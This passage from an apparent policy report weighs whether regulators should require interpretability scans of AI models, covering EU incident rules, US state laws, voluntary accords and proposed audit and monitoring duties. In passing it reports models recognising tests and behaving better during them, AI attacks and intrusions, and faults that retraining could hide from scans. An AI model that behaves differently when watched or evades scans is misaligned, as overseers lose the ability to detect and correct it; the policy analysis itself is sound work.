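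After a serious incident, a signatory must investigate the cause. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it must normally submit a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could do this without reading activations, by rerunning the incident with different instructions, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7's attack.

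The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a broader power over the AI systems it supervises. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the office may order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them, and may fine those that refuse. The provision doesn't specify what kind of explanation is sufficient. A company could supply documents, test results and reruns of a disputed answer, but no current method could give officials a complete account of the computation behind that answer.

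### American laws, bills and promises

Frontier AI laws in the United States come from the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with international texts up to June 2026. It finds that all of them require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. The texts differ on whether an outsider has to evaluate the model.

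| Law or bill | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Optional |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Compulsory |
| Michigan, H.B. 4668 | Not close to approval in June 2026 | Compulsory |
| Massachusetts, S. 2630 | At an early stage in June 2026 | Optional |

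Where outside evaluation is optional, developers still have to disclose whether they used it. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required it, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law. CSIS reports fierce opposition in New York.

Both laws bind only developers of the largest models. California's law, S.B. 53, also requires them to publish a report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any third-party evaluations, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Developers can include white-box findings in these reports, as Anthropic already does in its system cards, but they don't have to. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised an interpretability scan that found no problems as proof that its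 model was safe might therefore have to defend that claim.

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. A House bill of 23 July 2026 would require frontier developers to disclose information and undergo third-party audits (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). It would also let the Department of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

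The same deadline applies to another House bill, H.R. 8094, which a bipartisan group introduced in March 2026. It would make developers of certain large models disclose the sources of their training data and the models' known limitations and evaluation results. Alston Privacy says the bill is meant to inform the public rather than regulate AI. Representative Beyer, a supporter, argued that such disclosures could help users recognise limitations that might lead to wrongly rejected loans or faulty medical decisions. A summary of ordinary test results would satisfy the evaluation requirement.

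In the meantime, the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that lets companies volunteer their models for government testing before release. According to CSIS, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies then made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with the president on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies'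 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these reported commitments involves examining a model's internals. An auditor can check whether a company has a safety team and whether it follows its own procedures without looking at the model's activations. The accord could still lead to more white-box work if auditors ask for it, but they would then have to judge the results without an agreed procedure.

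*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no standard system for checking its experiments. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

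Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines, such as testing every method on a randomised network, reporting unfavourable cases and using experiments to confirm correlations. They warn against treating these as a checklist that proves a study correct, and think researchers should try any such guidelines in practice before auditors rely on them. Auditors hired by the end of December are therefore unlikely to be able to use them.

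### Government support for the research

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommends that the government "invest in AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs" and proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The plan also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.

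The plan is still the administration's guiding AI strategy, but it doesn't require developers to examine their models. It also doesn't provide money by itself, since Congress controls federal spending. CSIS found few concrete details about how the administration intends to carry out this and related recommendations.

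## The argument that regulators should not yet require model scans

The case against requiring model scans takes up only a few sentences of Amodei's April 2025 essay. Amodei called the practice nascent and undeveloped, and wrote that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted the law to require companies to disclose their safety practices instead. Spelled out in full, the argument is:

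1. A legal duty has to state what a company must do, what result counts as compliance, and how someone else can check.
2. Interpretability is too undeveloped to supply these for a scan.
3. A duty to disclose safety practices can meet all three conditions now, and companies would learn from one another's disclosures.
4. For now, therefore, the law should require disclosure and not the scan.

The argument depends on its first premise, which Amodei left unstated. A participant in an online discussion of a draft of the EU's Code of Practice similarly argued that the Code was supposed to set outcomes, and that interpretability techniques weren't yet good enough to make compulsory.

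Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to comply with a scanning requirement, so the argument deserves close scrutiny. But it is hard to tell which rule would suit Anthropic best. Disclosure would be a small burden because the company already publishes long reports on its models. A scanning requirement might hurt its competitors more, since Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and, according to the same essay, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. When Amodei called for much stricter rules in June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

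The second premise is true of a general scan. Investigators in blind tests missed many planted faults, and nobody knows how often they would miss natural ones. The premise is less true of probes for a single known danger, because companies have measured their error rates. The first premise is too strict. Laws often set a goal and let companies choose the method, as the EU's Code does when it asks for state-of-the-art evaluations. The argument is therefore strong against requiring every model to pass a scan, but it does not rule out every duty that involves a model's internals.

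### Could a mandate create the missing standards?

Standards might develop faster if companies had to meet them. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that competing companies may resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, and that mandates, outside audits and public benchmarks could make openness worthwhile. Insurers and large customers could also press companies by asking for evidence about a model's internals before they cover or buy it.

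A mandate has to name a method, and the method may soon be outdated. A law passed in 2024 would probably have required sparse autoencoders, the leading method at the time. By March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given them lower priority, and companies could have spent years complying with an outdated rule. A mandate would bring in money and staff, but it couldn't provide a list of the faults in a real model.

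A law could still improve the measurements, for example by requiring each large developer to plant faults in copies of its own model, let independent investigators search for them, and publish how many they found. Researchers already know how to run such tests, but voluntary effort has fallen short. In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of its safety goals, that it had tested its safety arguments on model organisms (models deliberately given faults) less extensively than it had intended.

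### What disclosure leaves to the company

Disclosure rules let companies choose what to do and report, a complaint that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes about California's S.B. 53. The group argues that the law doesn't stop a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The group cites a report commissioned by California's governor, which uses the tobacco industry to show how companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

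Amodei would reply that disclosure lets the public see which companies behave more responsibly and so encourages a "race to the top". It also gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. That seems right, but a company can look responsible by describing one impressive finding and leaving out ten failed searches.

A law can reduce this problem by specifying what a company must report. For each examination, it could require the company to state the method, the model version, the number of prompts, the controls, and any contrary results. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave results for all 14 steering directions, so readers could see that the worst result was not typical. Reporting only the highest or lowest figure would have been accurate but misleading.

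A law would also need to set when results are due. Anthropic warned in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap, that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by its release date. A law could let companies publish such results after release but set a deadline, so that a report left empty at launch is eventually completed.

### Limits on models that nobody can inspect

Perhaps developers should have to be more careful about releasing a model that nobody can inspect properly. Amodei's essay gives this view some support. He expected very powerful systems soon, and wrote that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

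Thorough tests of a model's behaviour could justify its release even if nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the same basis, because trials have measured what the drugs do. Unlike a drug, however, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and suppressing that recognition sometimes made it misbehave. There is therefore a good case for strict limits where a failure would be catastrophic and the model may have recognised its tests. For example, a regulator could let such a model answer engineers' questions about a power grid but not operate the grid unsupervised.

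In 2025 Amodei preferred a different way to gain time. He wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. Poor understanding is still a reason for delay under this plan, but the delay depends on governments and companies choosing to slow down once they have the lead.

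### When a required scan gives false assurance

A compulsory scan might make people less safe if they trust its result too much. Sengupta and colleagues favour mandates but warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence.

The effect of requiring a scan depends on whether companies add it to their other tests or use it to replace them. Suppose that 100 models have a dangerous fault and that ordinary tests catch 60 of them. Suppose also that a scan catches 30% of the models the tests catch and 30% of those they miss. Ordinary tests alone would miss 40 faulty models, and adding the scan would reduce this to 28. But if companies treated the scan as sufficient and stopped the other tests, 70 would be missed.

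A pass mark also gives companies a reason to keep trying until they pass. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing each scan, and the company scans it up to ten times, retraining it slightly after each failure. If the attempts are independent and the retraining never removes the fault, the model has a 65% chance of passing at least once. Retraining could also make the fault harder for the scan to detect. Amodei wants developers to keep scans out of training for this reason, but that would be very hard if a scan decided whether a company could sell its model.

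Defenders of a mandate can answer that regulators could limit the number of attempts, require companies to report all of them, and treat a pass as one piece of evidence among several. These rules would help, but regulators still wouldn't know how much weight to give a pass.

### Duties a regulator could impose now

Several duties would make use of a model's internals without requiring it to pass a scan.

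| Duty | What it presupposes | Do current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the examinations done | Records of what the company ran and found | Yes |
| Give auditors internal access | Skilled, independent auditors and secure ways to work | Largely, though there are few such auditors |
| Preserve activations after an incident | The exact model and a complete transcript | Yes, if the company kept both |
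| Run a named monitor | A defined danger, examples of it and measured error rates | For some kinds of misuse, but not for hidden deception |
| Pass a scan | An agreed list of faults, a known miss rate and a pass mark | No |

Giving auditors access is useful even while the methods are unreliable, because outsiders can then find out how unreliable they are. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Companies can provide more access than they usually do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

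The main drawback of deep access is security, since anyone who has it has more opportunity to steal the weights or tamper with the model. Auditors could reduce the risk by running their analyses on the company's own machines.

A company that keeps a model's weights and the text of a transcript can recompute the activations later, apart from small rounding differences, instead of storing them. The text of a 100,000-token transcript takes up less than a megabyte. Qwen3-32B's running list has 5,120 entries at each of its 64 layers, so storing it at two bytes per number takes about 0.66 megabytes per token, or 66 gigabytes for the same transcript, which is about as much space as the model's weights need.

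A preservation duty should therefore cover the exact version of the model and everything it read and wrote, including hidden instructions and the results from its tools. This would conflict with some promises to customers, such as the "zero data retention" that Anthropic offers many of its customers, which could leave investigators without a transcript. Legislators would have to decide whether a serious incident justifies an exception, and monitoring would have to detect the incident before the company deleted the record.

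Regulators could require companies to use a specific monitoring method for dangers such as requests for help with cyberattacks, but that would be a mistake. The miss rate of Google's probe varied so much between types of jailbreak that a company could pass or fail depending on which attacks the regulator tested. A newer method, such as asking the model itself whether a conversation was harmful, might also work better than a probe. The regulator could instead specify the danger, set maximum rates for misses and false alarms, and test each company's monitor on attacks the company has not seen.

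AuditBench contains 14 kinds of planted fault, too few to establish that a scan of the whole model finds more than 90% of such faults. If a scan found all 14, a regulator could be 95% confident only that it finds more than about 81%. To establish a rate above 90% with the same confidence, the scan would have to find 29 different kinds without a miss. It would also have to clear 29 sound models without a false alarm to show that it wrongly flags fewer than 10%. Even then, the result would apply only to planted faults, and natural ones may be harder to find.

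### Ways to get from here to a standard

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for improving the evidence: a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a study after publication. Anyone could post a failed replication, a partial result or a criticism, which currently get lost in chat servers and forum threads. Practices that hold up well would become guidelines for auditors. Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and cite biologists' agreement on the least information anyone must report about certain gene experiments.

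They also propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, which could be valuable in audits. For example, the finding that Claude Mythos 5 showed signs of hidden doubt during its attack depends on the assumption that the autoencoder didn't add that judgement itself. If a later experiment refuted the assumption, the system could flag every audit that relied on it. The system would make weak claims easier to identify, but it wouldn't set a pass mark, and it would depend on researchers volunteering their time.

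The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes funding instead of mandates. It recommends that the American government support basic research through grants, prizes and tax credits, and that agencies sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups to find and fix weaknesses in systems used for national security. It also recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work.

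That preference requires a way to rank systems, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult to define. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops American technical standards, could start work on common measures, but calls this "potentially premature". Funding research is the safer part of the plan, because the government loses money if a funded method fails, whereas a bad ranking could lead agencies to choose a system that only looks easy to understand.

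A law could also tie its start date to technical progress. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, offer the triggers as a way to reduce the risk of regulating too early. They expect the triggers to help small companies in particular, because small companies find compliance hardest to afford.

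A requirement to scan models should depend on the scans' accuracy rather than their cost. Automatic labelling of features is already fairly cheap, but features from networks with random weights have received scores similar to those from trained networks. Legislators could require scans once an independent body confirms that a method finds at least 90% of newly planted faults and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of sound models.

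Such a trigger would have problems. The body would have to keep its test faults secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their methods to find those particular faults. Companies that didn't want the duty might also avoid developing a method good enough to trigger it. Public funding of the kind the memo recommends would make the trigger depend less on companies' cooperation.

### Where the 2027 goal and the longer forecast stand

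Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. No published measurement comes close to that goal, and only weeks remain if the deadline is the start of the year. Even with natural language autoencoders, auditors who lacked the training data usually failed to find a planted motive. Anthropic's pre-release audits also gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the four intrusions.

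Anthropic had also set itself a more modest target for 1 October 2026, which was to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in achieving the interpretability parts of this goal, but high confidence in the rest. On 19 October it retired the goal "in its current form" while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. In its update, the company said that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and features in all recent system cards, but did not say whether it had added signal beyond behavioral methods. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which led researchers to faulty training data, is a good example of such a signal, but a single success doesn't show that interpretability would reveal most problems.

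Amodei bet that interpretability would reach the standard of a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, which means between April 2030 and April 2035, so it is too early to judge whether he was right. The Federation of American Scientists' memo attributes the forecast to "AI companies", but it was one executive's bet.

Amodei's forecast matters for regulation because powerful models may arrive before reliable scans do. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. That is three years before the earliest date in the forecast. Automated research might also speed up interpretability, but a government can't count on this, so it needs rules that work without a reliable scan.

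### What Anthropic asks for now

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear, especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. He wants the government to regulate the most powerful models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

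The evidence of danger had changed, so his view that disclosure would be enough for the time being no longer holds. His argument against a compulsory scan still holds, because interpretability had not become reliable enough to set a pass mark.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, turns this into proposed rules. They would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such companies would have to:

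- test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research;
- publish a report on these risks at least every six months;
- engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The framework doesn't require anyone to scan a model or read its activations. Evaluators would get an unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, but unlike the EU's Code, the framework doesn't specify access to model internals. One proposed ground for government action is that an evaluator had too little time or access to do a sound evaluation. An evaluator who needed activations and couldn't get them might be able to cite this ground.

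Anthropic accepts that no mature system of independent evaluation exists, but it would still require companies to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's passage, while the government develops standards and funding. This proposal is compatible with opposing a compulsory scan, because an evaluator can change methods as the science improves. But it weakens any general claim that a practice must mature before the law can require it.

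In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to conduct alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability, but its recommendations for the whole industry do not name interpretability as a method. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, preferably judged by third parties. A developer could base the argument on activation readings, behavioural tests or tight restrictions. This flexibility suits an immature science, though it leaves the judges to decide what counts as strong. Anthropic's own plan is also easy to change, since the safety goals in its roadmap are non-binding, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

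Critics doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its published position. The framework opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's own proposals. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress later leaked, and Mowshowitz thought it would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

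Anthropic plans to publish a further proposal by 15 December 2026 on the funding, independence and access of evaluators who work inside AI companies. If the proposal includes access to activations, those evaluators could check readings that outsiders have had to take largely on trust.
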